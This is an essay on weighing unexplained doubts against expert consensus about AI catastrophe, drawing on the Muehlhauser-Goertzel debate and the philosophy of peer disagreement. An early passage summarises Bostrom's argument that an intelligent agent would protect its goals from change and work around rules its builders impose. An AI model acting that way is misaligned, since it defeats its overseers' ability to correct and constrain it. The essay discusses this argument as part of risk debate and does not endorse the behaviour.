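# How much weight to give an unexplained doubt against expert consensus on AI risk

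## The question: strong convictions with weak arguments

Many researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential). Others think the danger is slight or far off. Some people in both camps hold their view much more strongly than the reasons they can give would support. Inarticulate dissent is disagreement with a prevailing view by someone in this position. How much weight the dissenter and others should give it matters in AI safety because people commit money and careers based on judgments that nobody can yet check against the outcome.

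One of the plainest admissions of the gap comes from a written debate in early 2012 between Ben Goertzel, chairman of the AI company Novamente, and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute. The institute was a non-profit that studied the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), the two started out agreeing that AGI was likely within the century and that it was a possible existential risk that called for careful work.

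In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser and Goertzel disagreed about what a very intelligent machine would want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that certain intermediate goals, such as protecting one's final goal from change, would help an agent with almost any purpose, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Muehlhauser defended this argument on the ground that intelligent systems work by making plans, and that a good enough planner would pursue these intermediate goals and get around any rule its builders had imposed. Goertzel replied that Bostrom had claimed only that such goals are useful for a "wide range" of purposes, which may not include the purposes of the machines people actually build. A claim about nearly all feasible purposes would support the conclusion, but Goertzel did not believe that claim. Muehlhauser did not answer this objection.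 He referred readers to Bostrom's paper and ended the exchange, leaving Goertzel the last word.

Goertzel closed by remarking that intuition had guided the discussion throughout. The people at the Singularity Institute felt strongly that AGI would be disastrous, but their arguments established only that it "might plausibly kill everyone". Goertzel admitted to the same fault: "In my case just like yours, reason is far weaker than intuition." He had a strong intuition that OpenCog, his own AGI project, could reach human-level intelligence and would turn out benevolent if its makers raised it properly, but he could fully argue only that this seemed plausible.

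Earlier in the debate, Goertzel had advised people to listen to their heart, gut and intuition even when the logical reasons are not apparent. Muehlhauser replied that this sounded like common sense but was too vague, and asked how anyone would program an AI to follow it. The complaint is fair, because advice to listen to a gut feeling is little use without some idea of how much the feeling should change a belief.

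### Judging intuitions by their reliability

On 10 May 2012 the computer engineer Wei Dai raised Goertzel's remark on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI. In *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, Dai (2012) suggested that onlookers to a dispute already estimate, often without noticing, how reliable each party's intuitions are, and then adopt a weighted mixture of the two positions. If a pessimist puts the chance of disaster at 90% and an optimist at 30%, an onlooker who trusts the pessimist's intuition twice as much arrives at 70%. Onlookers can base the weights on the mental process that probably produced each intuition, how many people share it, and how accurate each person's intuitions have been in the past.

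Dai wanted onlookers to deliberately consider such facts and the disputants to supply them. When an important decision was at stake, the disputants could also pretend to be onlookers to their own dispute and act on "reliability-adjusted" intuitions instead of their raw ones. This is the most useful part of the proposal and the hardest to carry out, because a strong intuition does not feel like a single piece of evidence of unknown reliability.

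The comments under the post showed how little evidence there was to go on. One commenter noted that Goertzel had run an AGI company with more than a hundred employees during the dot-com boom and had believed it was close to success when the bubble burst. Since AGI still seemed distant in 2012, the commenter counted this against his intuition about OpenCog. This is a single case, though, and it bears more on whether Goertzel could build AGI than on whether that AGI would be benevolent. Another commenter proposed tracing an intuition to its cause. If it came from something that would count as evidence once written out properly, it deserves the weight of an argument; if it came from a source one would normally disregard, that counts against it. The rule is sensible, but a dissenter who cannot explain an intuition usually cannot say where it came from.

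The commenters drew a comparison with mathematics. Many results in topology are counter-intuitive, but students who work on them for a while get a better sense of what is likely to be true, because proofs and counterexamples keep correcting them. One commenter noted that there was not much actual AI at the time to correct anybody's intuitions in the same way. There is a great deal now, which helps with hunches about present systems but rather less with those about systems far more capable than any yet built.

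Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reject this whole approach. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* (2025), they tell readers to examine the arguments on both sides, judge for themselves, and treat any explanation of why experts disagree as an afterthought. They also fault some eminent scientists for dismissing the danger without offering much of a counterargument. This is good advice for a reader with the time and background to follow the arguments, but it doesn't help someone who has already followed them, found no error, and still does not believe the conclusion.

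### Two doubters

Such a person, here called the unmoved reader, is one of two doubters to keep in mind. The unmoved reader has gone through the case for AI catastrophe, cannot fault any step of it, and remains unconvinced. Real people come close to this. Sempere (2023), for example, allowed in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* that the feeling of uneasiness might deserve more weight than the reasons that came with it.

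The other is the uneasy researcher, who works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. This person accepts that the danger is serious and senses that the field's main methods will fail, but cannot say how. The unmoved reader is less worried than the relevant experts, and the uneasy researcher is more worried. Any rule for weighing unexplained doubt has to treat both the same way, because a rule that favored one of them would just be a way to reach a preferred answer about AI.

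In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, Dai (2025) later gave a personal example of the uneasy researcher. Dai felt "inexplicably bad" on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining the AI company Anthropic to work on alignment, even though Dai had said repeatedly that more philosophers should work on the subject. Dai woke one morning with an explanation. Some safety problems are legible, meaning that company leaders and policymakers can understand them and are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system until they are solved. Others are illegible to the same people, who may therefore allow the release with the problems unsolved. Solving a legible problem removes a reason for delay and so leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. On this reasoning, a talented person who works on legible problems may do no good, or even some harm. Dai thought these considerations had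 guided Dai's own choice of what to work on for some time before they became conscious.

The episode shows that a doubt can contain an argument its owner has not yet found. It is weaker evidence that most doubts do, because people seldom publish the feelings that never turned into arguments. A reason found after the feeling may also have been invented to justify it, and the person who had the feeling is badly placed to tell. The argument drew mixed reactions. One commenter had an unexplained doubt about it too, saying that it set off "alarm bells" because it advised against doing something straightforwardly good for fear of how others would respond, but that this did not make it wrong.

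An outside observer can find it hard to tell an intuition of this kind from a borrowed opinion. Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *The problem of graceful deference*, describes people who object to reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in human reproduction. They state a concern, concede that it does not hold up, stay uncomfortable, and produce another. Benson-Tilsen suspects that many of them are repeating a judgment picked up from society and making up reasons for it, but accepts that some may have good and true intuitions they have not yet made explicit. The unmoved reader could be in either position. Someone who has absorbed the general attitude that talk of human extinction is silly will find the case for it unconvincing, and will have as much trouble saying why as someone with a sound intuition.

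### Whose consensus

Someone who dissents from "the consensus on AI risk" could be disagreeing with any of at least three groups, each with a claim to be the relevant experts.

- Machine-learning researchers build and study the learning systems on which modern AI rests. They know how those systems behave, but most of them do not study catastrophe and many have given it little thought.
- AI safety researchers have spent the most time on the arguments about catastrophe. Many of them entered the field because they already found those arguments convincing, so their agreement is partly a result of who joined.
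- Generalist forecasters are people with good records of predicting events across many subjects. They have shown skill in judging probabilities, mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and they need have no special knowledge of AI.

The unmoved reader may disagree with AI safety researchers but agree with many forecasters. The uneasy researcher may be the only person on a laboratory's alignment team with that doubt, while machine-learning researchers at large have no settled opinion on the methods at issue. How much opposition each doubt faces therefore depends on which group it is compared with.

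Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work that began the present era of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that Hinton and Bengio now warn of the dangers of superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses those dangers. They take such a split as a sign of an immature field, but concede that it does not establish their own view. The split still weakens the case for simply deferring to experts, since someone who defers must first choose which expert to follow.

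Counting the people who hold a view can also exaggerate how many have thought the question through. Benson-Tilsen recalls being asked, around 2016, why someone should work on decision theory, the formal study of choice. Benson-Tilsen answered with a chain of technical considerations about the design of possible agents. A more candid answer would have been that Yudkowsky was working on it, it seemed interesting, and Benson-Tilsen knew mathematics. When many people give the technical answer and few give the candid one, one person's judgment comes to look like a conclusion that a whole community reached independently.

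### Putting a number on a doubt

A small amount of probability theory makes the idea of a reliable intuition more exact. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Odds express the same belief as a ratio: a credence of 20% means one chance in favour for every four against, or odds of 1:4. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of that evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To take account of the evidence, one multiplies:

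new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an onlooker has a credence of 20% in an AI catastrophe and then meets the unmoved reader. The onlooker guesses that a careful person would report such a doubt with probability 0.3 if the world is heading for catastrophe and 0.6 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or one half, so the odds of catastrophe fall from 1:4 to 1:8 and the onlooker's credence falls to about 11%.

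These inputs are invented, and in any real case people would argue over what they should be. If people like the unmoved reader would feel the same doubt whether or not catastrophe was coming, perhaps because the idea resembles science fiction, then the ratio is 1 and the onlooker should stay at 20%, however deeply the reader feels the doubt. A stronger feeling counts for more only to the extent that strong feelings are right more often than weak ones. A second doubter who picked up the doubt from the unmoved reader adds no evidence, but one of the same quality who reached it independently would halve the odds again, to 1:16, or about 6%.

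### What to believe, what to say and what to work on

To avoid counting a doubt twice, people need to know which part of an opinion is its holder's own. Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, defines an independent impression as what you would believe about something if you ignored the fact that others disagree. It can draw on any of their reasons you know, but not on the mere fact that they hold their view. An all-things-considered view also counts that fact as evidence. According to *Independent impression*, an entry in the EA Forum's reference guide for people interested in effective charity, Yudkowsky had already suggested the term in 2008 in a discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias.

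A person can rationally believe one thing while another still seems true to them. Barnett's *Six Roles for Inclination* describes someone who works a mathematics problem and gets 3, finds 4 in the back of the book, then checks the working three times and still gets 3. The sensible conclusion is that the answer is probably 4, though 3 still seems right. Barnett calls this persistent seeming an inclination, and it is close to what Aird means by an independent impression. The unmoved reader might be in the same state, thinking catastrophe fairly likely because well-informed people do, while still finding it incredible.

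In practice, the line between what people have checked themselves and what they have taken from others can blur. According to the EA Forum entry, the economist Robin Hanson objected in 2009 that there are many degrees of indirection between the two. This is a particular problem for dissenters who can't explain their doubts, because they can't list the reasons for their impression and remove the borrowed ones.

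Given this distinction, we can ask separately what a doubter should believe, tell others, and work on. The first question concerns the doubter's all-things-considered view, and philosophers have long disagreed about how far that view should move towards the experts.

Aird recommends being willing to report an independent impression even when experts disagree, and making clear that it is an impression. Barnett gives an example of what can go wrong when people don't do this. Two equally good doctors reach opposite diagnoses and then compare notes. The more modest doctor suspends judgment, while the other sticks with their diagnosis. A patient who hears only their final opinions will side with the stubborn doctor, and so will count that doctor's judgment twice.

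Barnett gives another example, in which a team of five answers logic problems by majority vote. The best player, Violet, is right 90% of the time, the other four are each right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. If everybody votes for their own answer, the team is right about 93% of the time. If everybody copies Violet, it is right 90% of the time. With these figures, the team's accuracy doesn't change if only one player copies Violet. If two players copy, Violet's answer has three of the five votes, so the team does no better than Violet alone. The value of speaking from one's own impression therefore depends on how many others are already deferring. It also depends on the players making different mistakes, because if Violet errs only on problems that everyone else also gets wrong, the others may as well copy.

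People disagree more sharply about what to work on. Aird bases decisions, including career decisions, on the all-things-considered view. Aird's own impression is that an unrecoverable dystopia may be more likely than extinction and deserves more attention than it gets, but few people who have thought hard about such risks agree, and Aird takes that into account when choosing research. A commenter on the post argued that researchers should follow their own impressions instead. If they all did, the spread of work across a field would roughly match the spread of its members' judgments, whereas researchers who all act on the same blended view may concentrate on the most likely scenario. The commenter added that people understand their own view of a problem better than one they have taken on trust, and may work harder on it. Aird accepted the points about understanding and motivation but not the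 one about the spread of work, because people have different skills and a community can plan how to divide the work. Both sides allow that a person may reasonably work on an idea that is probably wrong, so deciding what to pursue needs different standards from deciding what to believe.

Goertzel touched on the same point in 2012. He told Muehlhauser that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, even a large one, while stopping other people's work takes either an ironclad argument or a great deal of hysteria. This is roughly how modern societies behave, but as a rule for AI it needs a qualification, because it suits projects whose failure mainly harms the people who chose them. An alignment researcher who spends three years on a mistaken hunch loses that time and some of a funder's money. If Goertzel had built a human-level OpenCog and been wrong about its benevolence, people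 who never shared his intuition would have suffered the consequences.

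## Philosophical arguments about disagreeing with peers and experts

Philosophers began to study disagreement closely only in this century. Most of their work concerns epistemic peers, people about as likely as you to be right on a given question. Someone more likely to be right is your epistemic superior, and you are their inferior. There is little dispute about these unequal cases. As Croce observes in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, an inferior should generally move towards the superior's view, though philosophers still debate whether the inferior should adopt it outright.

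The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and bias among the factors that determine how well placed someone is to judge a question. Two people can differ on all of these and still be peers if the differences cancel out. The uneasy researcher is plausibly a peer of the colleagues on the same alignment team. The unmoved reader has probably spent less time on the case for AI catastrophe than the people who make it. That would make those people the reader's superiors on this question, unless they have some bias that offsets the advantage.

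A strong conviction can make it hard to treat anyone as a peer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who considers a friend an equally good judge of whether the planet is warming. Before hearing the friend's opinion, this person is already so sure of the answer that they would be 95% confident the friend was wrong if the friend denied warming. That is reasonable when the conviction rests on evidence the person can point to. But a doubter with an equally strong feeling and no such evidence could dismiss every expert in the same way.

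True peers are also rare. King (2012), in *Disagreement*, points out that peers would need the same evidence, equal skill in judging it, and good reason to think they were equal in both. If intuitions count as evidence, a dissenter who can't explain their doubt never has quite the same evidence as the people who disagree with them, so none of those people is a true peer. The dissenter still can't ignore everybody. King suggests that in most real disputes people cannot tell who is better placed, and finds it plausible that a rational believer needs some reason to think they are better placed themselves. The encyclopedia makes a similar point with body weight. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but if you can't tell which is heavier, you should act much as you would if they did.

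### The restaurant bill and the equal weight view

The best-known example comes from the philosopher David Christensen. Five friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the bill evenly. You do the sum in your head and are highly confident that each person owes $43. A friend does the same and is highly confident that the answer is $45. You have both been equally good at such sums in the past, and neither of you is especially tired or alert tonight. Christensen concludes that you should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43.

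On the equal weight view, a peer's opinion should count as much as your own in any disagreement between you. If you have a credence of 0.7 in some claim and your peer has 0.3, you should both move to 0.5. The compromise is between degrees of belief, so the restaurant case gives no reason to think that each person owes $44.

Richard Feldman, another defender of the view, appeals to symmetry. He argues that when someone as sensible and careful as you has studied the same information and reached the opposite conclusion, neither of you has a privileged position, so both should suspend judgment. Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, finds the same idea in the ancient sceptics and in the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that such a conflict should reduce a person to "a state of neutrality".

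Adam Elga argues for the equal weight view by considering what would follow if it were false. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident, whenever you and a peer disagreed, that the peer was wrong. After many disagreements, you would conclude that you had the better record and so were the better judge. It would be absurd to reach that conclusion without checking a single answer.

Suppose the unmoved reader puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5%, and a safety researcher whom the reader regards as a peer puts it at 45%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 25%. If the uneasy researcher gives the field's main methods a 10% chance of working and a colleague gives them 60%, both should move to 35%. The experts have to move as far as the doubters, even though the doubters can't explain their doubts, because on this view an opinion's weight depends on its holder's reliability. An expert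 might reply that people who can't explain a belief are less reliable. That could well be true, but the expert would need evidence for it from outside the dispute.

### The independence principle

The requirement for outside evidence is called the independence principle. It requires you to set aside the reasoning behind your own opinion when you judge how much another person's is worth. At the restaurant, you may discount your friend's answer of $45 because your friend has had too much wine or because you checked your sum twice, but not because the right answer is $43. Without this rule, anyone could dismiss any number of experts on the grounds that their conclusion was wrong.

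The unmoved reader therefore can't dismiss safety researchers as gullible for believing in something as far-fetched as an AI catastrophe, and the uneasy researcher can't dismiss colleagues as shallow for trusting methods that are going to fail. Either could fairly point to an expert's financial interest or poor past predictions. But people who don't know what their doubt rests on will find the rule unusually hard to follow, because they can't easily tell whether their low opinion of the experts is separate from that doubt.

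Some cases are hard to reconcile with the principle. If your friend says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, Christensen and Elga both accept that you may more or less dismiss the answer, but they have to explain why without relying on your own calculation. Jennifer Lackey, who defends a position between the extremes, gives the example of a colleague who suddenly denies that 2 + 2 = 4. Lackey thinks you may keep such a belief because you had very strong grounds for it beforehand, and because you know more about your own alertness and sincerity than about your colleague's. The most likely explanation is that something has gone wrong with the colleague.

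Christensen replies that strong prior grounds for a belief are not enough to dismiss someone who disagrees. Before a draw with a million tickets, you have excellent grounds for believing that your friend's ticket will lose, and you become even surer when you compare the numbers afterwards and find no match. If your friend then checks the ticket and cries "I won!", it would be unreasonable to conclude that they can't read numbers.

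To an unmoved reader, talk of human extinction may sound as absurd as a $450 share of a restaurant bill that totals less than that. But anyone at the table can quickly see that one share can't exceed the total. A reader who could show something similar about AI catastrophe would have an argument. Without one, the feeling of absurdity is part of what is in dispute, so the reader can't use it to disqualify the other side.

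### Kelly's total evidence view

The equal weight view requires someone who has judged the evidence correctly to change their credence as much as a peer who has misjudged it. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some hypothesis. You arrive at 0.2, while your peer badly overrates the evidence and arrives at 0.8. On the equal weight view, you should both move to 0.5. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, finds this implausible, because the evidence itself no longer makes any difference to what either person should believe.

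Kelly adds a case in which both people are wrong. The evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one person arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They split the difference and settle on 0.8. If the equal weight view is right, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence, although neither person had a good reason for a credence close to that.

Kelly raises a further objection by comparing opinions with litmus paper. We treat red litmus paper as evidence of acid because it reliably turns red in acid. We likewise treat a weather forecaster's opinion as evidence of rain because the forecaster is reliably right. Kelly sees no justification for a rule that ignores the litmus paper and counts only the opinions once two peers have stated them.

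Defenders of equal weight reply that misleading evidence is still evidence. Someone whose capable colleague has checked and approved a proof may reasonably trust it, even if both have missed a subtle error. Christensen also distinguishes how people respond to a disagreement from what they end up believing. The two people who settle on 0.8 may have responded sensibly to each other, even though their final belief carries over the mistake each had made earlier.

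In the earlier paper, Kelly had gone much further and argued that disagreement with a peer need not weaken a belief at all if you have examined the evidence thoroughly. Kelly later gave this up, partly because of a case in which a mathematician, working alone, proves a famous conjecture. The proof is sound, and the mathematician is rightly almost certain of it. Many colleagues then check the proof independently, and all of them wrongly conclude that it is unsound. Even though they are mistaken, it would be unreasonable for the mathematician to stay almost certain.

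On Kelly's total evidence view, what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and what other people have concluded from it. If the original evidence is strong and a single peer disagrees with you, you should change your view only a little, provided you read the evidence correctly. As more peers independently reach the same conclusion, their opinions count for more, until the original evidence hardly matters.

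This may be the most accurate of the three positions, but it gives little practical help to a dissenter who can't explain their doubt. If the case for catastrophe is weak, the unmoved reader should stay fairly close to 5%, and if it is strong, the reader should move most of the way towards the researchers. The same applies to the uneasy researcher's doubt about the field's methods. Neither can tell by introspection which situation they are in because, as Kelly accepts, bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning. The mathematician at least had a proof to recheck, and still had to move somewhat towards the opposing view.

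### Steadfast replies and the charge of self-defeat

On the steadfast view, you may sometimes keep your belief when a peer disagrees. One defence is that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one credence. If 0.7 and 0.65 are both reasonable responses to it, two people who hold those credences can keep them after learning that they disagree. A theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976 seems to rule this out. It shows that people cannot go on disagreeing if they start with the same prior probabilities, update by the rules of probability and know each other's opinions. Kelly objects that assuming the same priors amounts to assuming that people already agree on what any piece of evidence would show. People who disagree about AI catastrophe often disagree about that. Still, if 5% and 45% are both reasonable responses to the evidence, the evidence gives a reader who stays at 5% no reason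 to think that 5% is closer to the truth.

Alvin Plantinga offers another defence, arguing that all beliefs carry some risk of error and that we can do no better than believe what continues to seem true to us. Critics answer with an optical illusion in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. After measuring the lines, most people still see one as longer, but they would be wrong to believe that it is. It also seems to the unmoved reader that the experts are competent and have thought hard about the subject, and a reader who relies on how things seem has to take that into account too.

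Opponents of the equal weight view also claim that it undermines itself. Many able philosophers reject it, so a defender who gives their opinions equal weight should stop being confident that it is true. Elga, who defends the view, accepts that it would be incoherent if it applied to itself. He answers that disagreements about the view must be an exception, because anyone who follows a basic rule for forming beliefs has to assume that the rule is correct. Some critics find this exception arbitrary.

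Christensen gives a more modest answer, based on a principle he calls Minimal Humility. Suppose you think casually about a question for ten minutes and decide that a claim is true. You then learn that a thousand people, most of them much smarter and better informed, have thought about it at length and decided, independently and unanimously, that it is false. Obviously you should now think it false. Minimal Humility would also require you to reject Minimal Humility itself if enough experts rejected it, but nobody takes that as a reason to ignore a thousand experts. The charge of self-defeat therefore does little to defend either doubter. But the principle does not settle the matter against them, because experts on AI are not unanimous and many of them have influenced one another.

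### Insight that cannot be communicated

Peter van Inwagen and David Lewis, two leading philosophers, disagreed for years about free will. Van Inwagen thinks that people can act freely only if their actions are not fully determined by earlier events, and Lewis denied this. Each knew the other's arguments and respected the other's ability. In 1996, van Inwagen suggested that he might have some insight into the question that he could not communicate and that Lewis lacked.

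King tells a lightly fictionalized version of the story to show how much evidence two people can share and still disagree. Peter and David read the same books and articles, attend the same conferences, and spend the same number of hours thinking about freedom. Peter still has the intuition that freedom requires indeterminism, and David has the opposite intuition. Each can report his intuition, but that does not give it to the other person.

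This is close to the situation of the two doubters, who are still convinced after running out of arguments. If van Inwagen was entitled to his belief, they may be entitled to theirs. But Lewis could have said the same thing, because he too had intuitions that the other man could not share. Private evidence favours one side only if there is some special reason to think that side's evidence is better, and its being yours is not such a reason.

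Feldman gives an example of a disagreement in which both people plainly have private evidence. You and a friend stand at a window overlooking a college quad. You have equally good eyesight and know each other to be honest. You seem to see the dean standing in the middle of the lawn, and your friend sees nobody there. Neither of you can share your visual experience with the other, but you should both become much less confident about whether the dean is there.

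The example also suggests that someone's failure to notice something matters more when they had the same chance to notice it. Your friend's failure to see the dean counts against you because your friend was looking at the same lawn and would have seen anyone standing there. In the same way, the colleagues' lack of unease counts against the uneasy researcher's doubt if they have spent as long with the same systems, but it counts for much less if the researcher has run hundreds of experiments that they know only from summaries. The unmoved reader seldom has this kind of advantage over safety researchers, but a reader who has worked in a field where confident forecasts kept failing may have it over people who never have.

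Ralph Wedgwood defends the steadfast view without claiming any special insight. He thinks it is rational to have a fundamental trust in one's own faculties and intuitions that one does not extend to other people's. An outside observer would see the two sides of a peer disagreement as symmetrical, but Wedgwood holds that each party has to reason from their own point of view, and that from there it is rational to favour oneself.

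Critics reply that trusting yourself includes trusting your own judgment that the other person is just as competent, which gives you a reason to shift toward their view. They also object that the argument would justify too much, since if self-trust were enough to resist a peer, it is hard to see why it would not let an untrained patient resist a doctor. This second objection is more serious for the unmoved reader than for the uneasy researcher, because the reader is more likely to be disagreeing with people better placed to judge.

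Even if Wedgwood is right that both doubters could keep their convictions, so could every expert who disagrees with them. A funder deciding whether to back the uneasy researcher's project does not have the researcher's intuition to trust. The funder has only a report that a certain person feels a certain doubt, and has to ask how often such people are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that private evidence and self-trust justify standing firm most strongly when one person disagrees with one other. Someone who faces dozens of well-informed opponents would need a far larger advantage to justify standing firm, at least if those opponents reached their views independently.

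### When a consensus is strong evidence

Kelly warns that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", and borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Nearly all the philosophers of Cohen's generation who trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth. Most of those who trained at Harvard rejected it, as did the leading thinker there. Cohen could not believe this was an accident. Students who believe something because their teacher does may be as reliable as the teacher, but their agreement is not additional evidence.

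The weight of an expert consensus depends on how independently the experts formed their views, as an invented example shows. An onlooker starts with even odds on a claim about AI. Ten experts accept the claim, and each is twice as likely to accept it if it is true as if it is false, so each opinion has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the experts made up their minds independently, the onlooker should multiply the odds by 2 ten times, which gives 1,024 to 1. If all ten simply took their view from two independent sources, such as a pair of influential books, the onlooker should multiply by 2 only twice, which gives 4 to 1. A doubter then rejects the claim for reasons unconnected with the experts, and this opinion has a likelihood ratio of 3 in the other direction. The doubt lowers the odds to about 341 to 1 in the first case and 4 to 3 in the second.

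| | Ten independent experts | Ten experts resting on two sources |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the doubter | 1,024 to 1 (99.9%) | 4 to 1 (80%) |
| Odds after the doubter | about 341 to 1 (99.7%) | about 1.33 to 1 (57%) |

The same doubt has a negligible effect in one case and nearly cancels the consensus in the other. A ratio of 3 is generous to the doubt, since it makes one unexplained doubt more informative than any single expert's opinion. With a ratio of 2, the final odds would be 512 to 1 in the first case and 2 to 1 in the second. The arithmetic is the same for an unmoved reader who rejects the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe and an uneasy researcher who rejects the claim that the main alignment methods will work. Doubters who share a source should be discounted in the same way as experts who share one.

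Multiplying odds gives different answers from averaging them. Two people who each reach odds of 2 to 1 from separate evidence should both end up at 4 to 1 after sharing their odds, more confident than either was before. Averaging would leave them at 2 to 1, and fits better when two peers have judged the same evidence.

Experts usually rely on each other to some degree without simply copying. Lackey argues that an opinion can add evidence even when it depends on someone else's. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates the dispute with a logic exam in which you cheat by looking at the answers of three equally good students. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another, but you saw Chad copy from Beth, so it seems that his answer should not count. Lackey points out that before copying, Chad may have checked Beth's working, or at least considered whether she was reliable, and in either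 case his agreement is evidence. If he copied blindly, he was not behaving as a rational peer.

Barnett answers that the weight of an agreement depends on how far you could have predicted it in advance. If Chad always copies Beth, you knew he would agree, so his answer adds nothing. If he sometimes catches her mistakes, he might have disagreed, so his agreement is some evidence that she is right. Suppose Beth is right 90% of the time, and Chad catches half of her errors and never spoils a correct answer. When the two agree, they are right about 95% of the time. If Chad instead worked independently and was as accurate as Beth, they would be right about 99% of the time when they agreed. Similarly, an AI researcher's agreement with the argument for catastrophe adds more if they have seriously tried to refute it and failed than if they accept it because respected colleagues do.

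When many people use the same method, their opinions can count as one, even if they have never met or copied each other. Barnett imagines that millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, while one person, Dawn, judges by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. The millions say a certain chicken is male, and Dawn says it is female. An onlooker should think the two equally likely, because everyone who uses the strut would give the same answer. Safety researchers who all reason from the same few premises about goal-seeking machines may resemble the millions. So may machine-learning researchers who all judge future systems by how present ones behave. A doubter who reached a conclusion by a different method deserves more weight than a head count would give, provided that method is about as reliable.

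### Experts who think for themselves

An expert who defers to equally good colleagues is no less likely to be right than one who works alone, but deferring makes the group's agreement less informative to outsiders. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, proposes that experts keep their professional judgment separate from their private belief. For example, a doctor asked for a second opinion sets aside the first diagnosis and reports what the symptoms and test results suggest, even if the doctor privately gives the first diagnosis some weight. The second opinion is an independent impression in Aird's sense, and it can differ from the doctor's all-things-considered view.

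Dellsén supports the proposal with a short proof. It compares two groups of experts who differ in how far they depend on one another. Matching members of the two groups are equally likely to accept a claim, and the groups are equally likely to agree on the claim when it is true. The probability that the claim is true, given that everyone in a group accepts it, is

P(true | all accept) = P(all accept | true) × P(true) ÷ P(all accept)

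The numerator is the same for both groups. The experts who are more independent all agree less often overall, so their denominator is smaller and the fraction is larger. They agree on truths as often as the other group does, so they must agree less often on falsehoods.

The assumption that both groups agree equally often on truths is demanding, because people who copy each other agree more often on truths as well as on falsehoods. Dellsén shows that the result still holds without this assumption if the difference in dependence is large enough. For example, two experts might each be right 80% of the time about a claim that starts at even odds. If they work separately, they both accept the claim 64% of the time when it is true and 4% of the time when it is false, so a claim they both accept is true about 94% of the time. If one copies the other, those figures are 80% and 20%, and a claim they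 both accept is true only 80% of the time. Wright, in *Value of independence between experts*, disputes Dellsén's result but still sees value in autonomy, and argues that a group also gains when its members cover a wider range of relevant perspectives.

Dellsén accepts that autonomy has costs, since independent experts will probably agree on less and take longer to reach agreement. In later work, Dellsén limits the case for autonomy to people whom others might consult on the question. The uneasy researcher is one of them. If the researcher stayed quiet out of respect for the team's view, outsiders would think that one more expert had looked at the methods and found nothing wrong. Few people will consult the unmoved reader about AI, so that reader has less of this reason not to defer.

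Rules about what experts may count as evidence can also make what they say differ from what they believe. Dellsén compares science with a courtroom, where jurors have to disregard hearsay even when it would reasonably persuade them in private. Many sciences similarly expect researchers to accept a hypothesis based on systematic data and statistics rather than anecdotes and testimony. These rules limit the influence of researchers' enthusiasms, which makes the resulting consensus more trustworthy but slower to form. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did not publish its first assessment until 1990.

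The lack of a scientific consensus is weak evidence against a claim for which nobody could yet have gathered the right kind of data. This is largely the case for claims about AI systems much more capable than today's, whether alarming or reassuring. Published work also omits much of what experts privately suspect. Journals don't publish a researcher's sense that a method will fail, or a reader's sense that an argument with no visible flaw is wrong, so such doubts may be more common than the literature suggests. They can enter the literature only if somebody investigates them before the evidence meets the field's standards. Doing so is compatible with all of the views about disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a sceptic who thinks we should suspend judgment on every controversial question has said nothing about which ideas deserve further research.

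## Reasons to resist an argument one cannot answer

The equal weight view and its rivals are rules about other people's opinions. The unmoved reader also has to deal with an argument for AI catastrophe in which every step looks sound. Several writers think such a reader may go on disbelieving the conclusion without finding a flaw in the argument.

### Being unable to find the flaw

The blogger Scott Alexander defends resisting arguments one cannot answer in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first posted in January 2013. Alexander used to read pseudohistory, including Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. Alexander stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, whose theories were nearly as persuasive but contradicted one another. The story of Noah's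 Flood could not be both a memory of Atlantis sinking and a record of a shift in the Earth's orbit, for example. Alexander decided to ignore arguments about ancient history, however good they sounded, and to accept what professors of archaeology say.

Suppose a reader finds no flaw in 80% of the arguments they read for true conclusions, and in 80% of those for false ones. Finding no flaw then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so if they gave a conclusion a 5% probability before reading an argument for it, they should stay at 5%. If they found no flaw in only 40% of the arguments for false conclusions, the ratio would be 2, and they should move to about 9.5%.

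Few people know their own figures, but Alexander's experience suggests a rough test. Someone who can't fault any of five incompatible theories has missed a flaw in at least four. The unmoved reader could read the best case for AI catastrophe and then the best case that AI will be an ordinary technology. If both seem unanswerable, neither should move the reader much.

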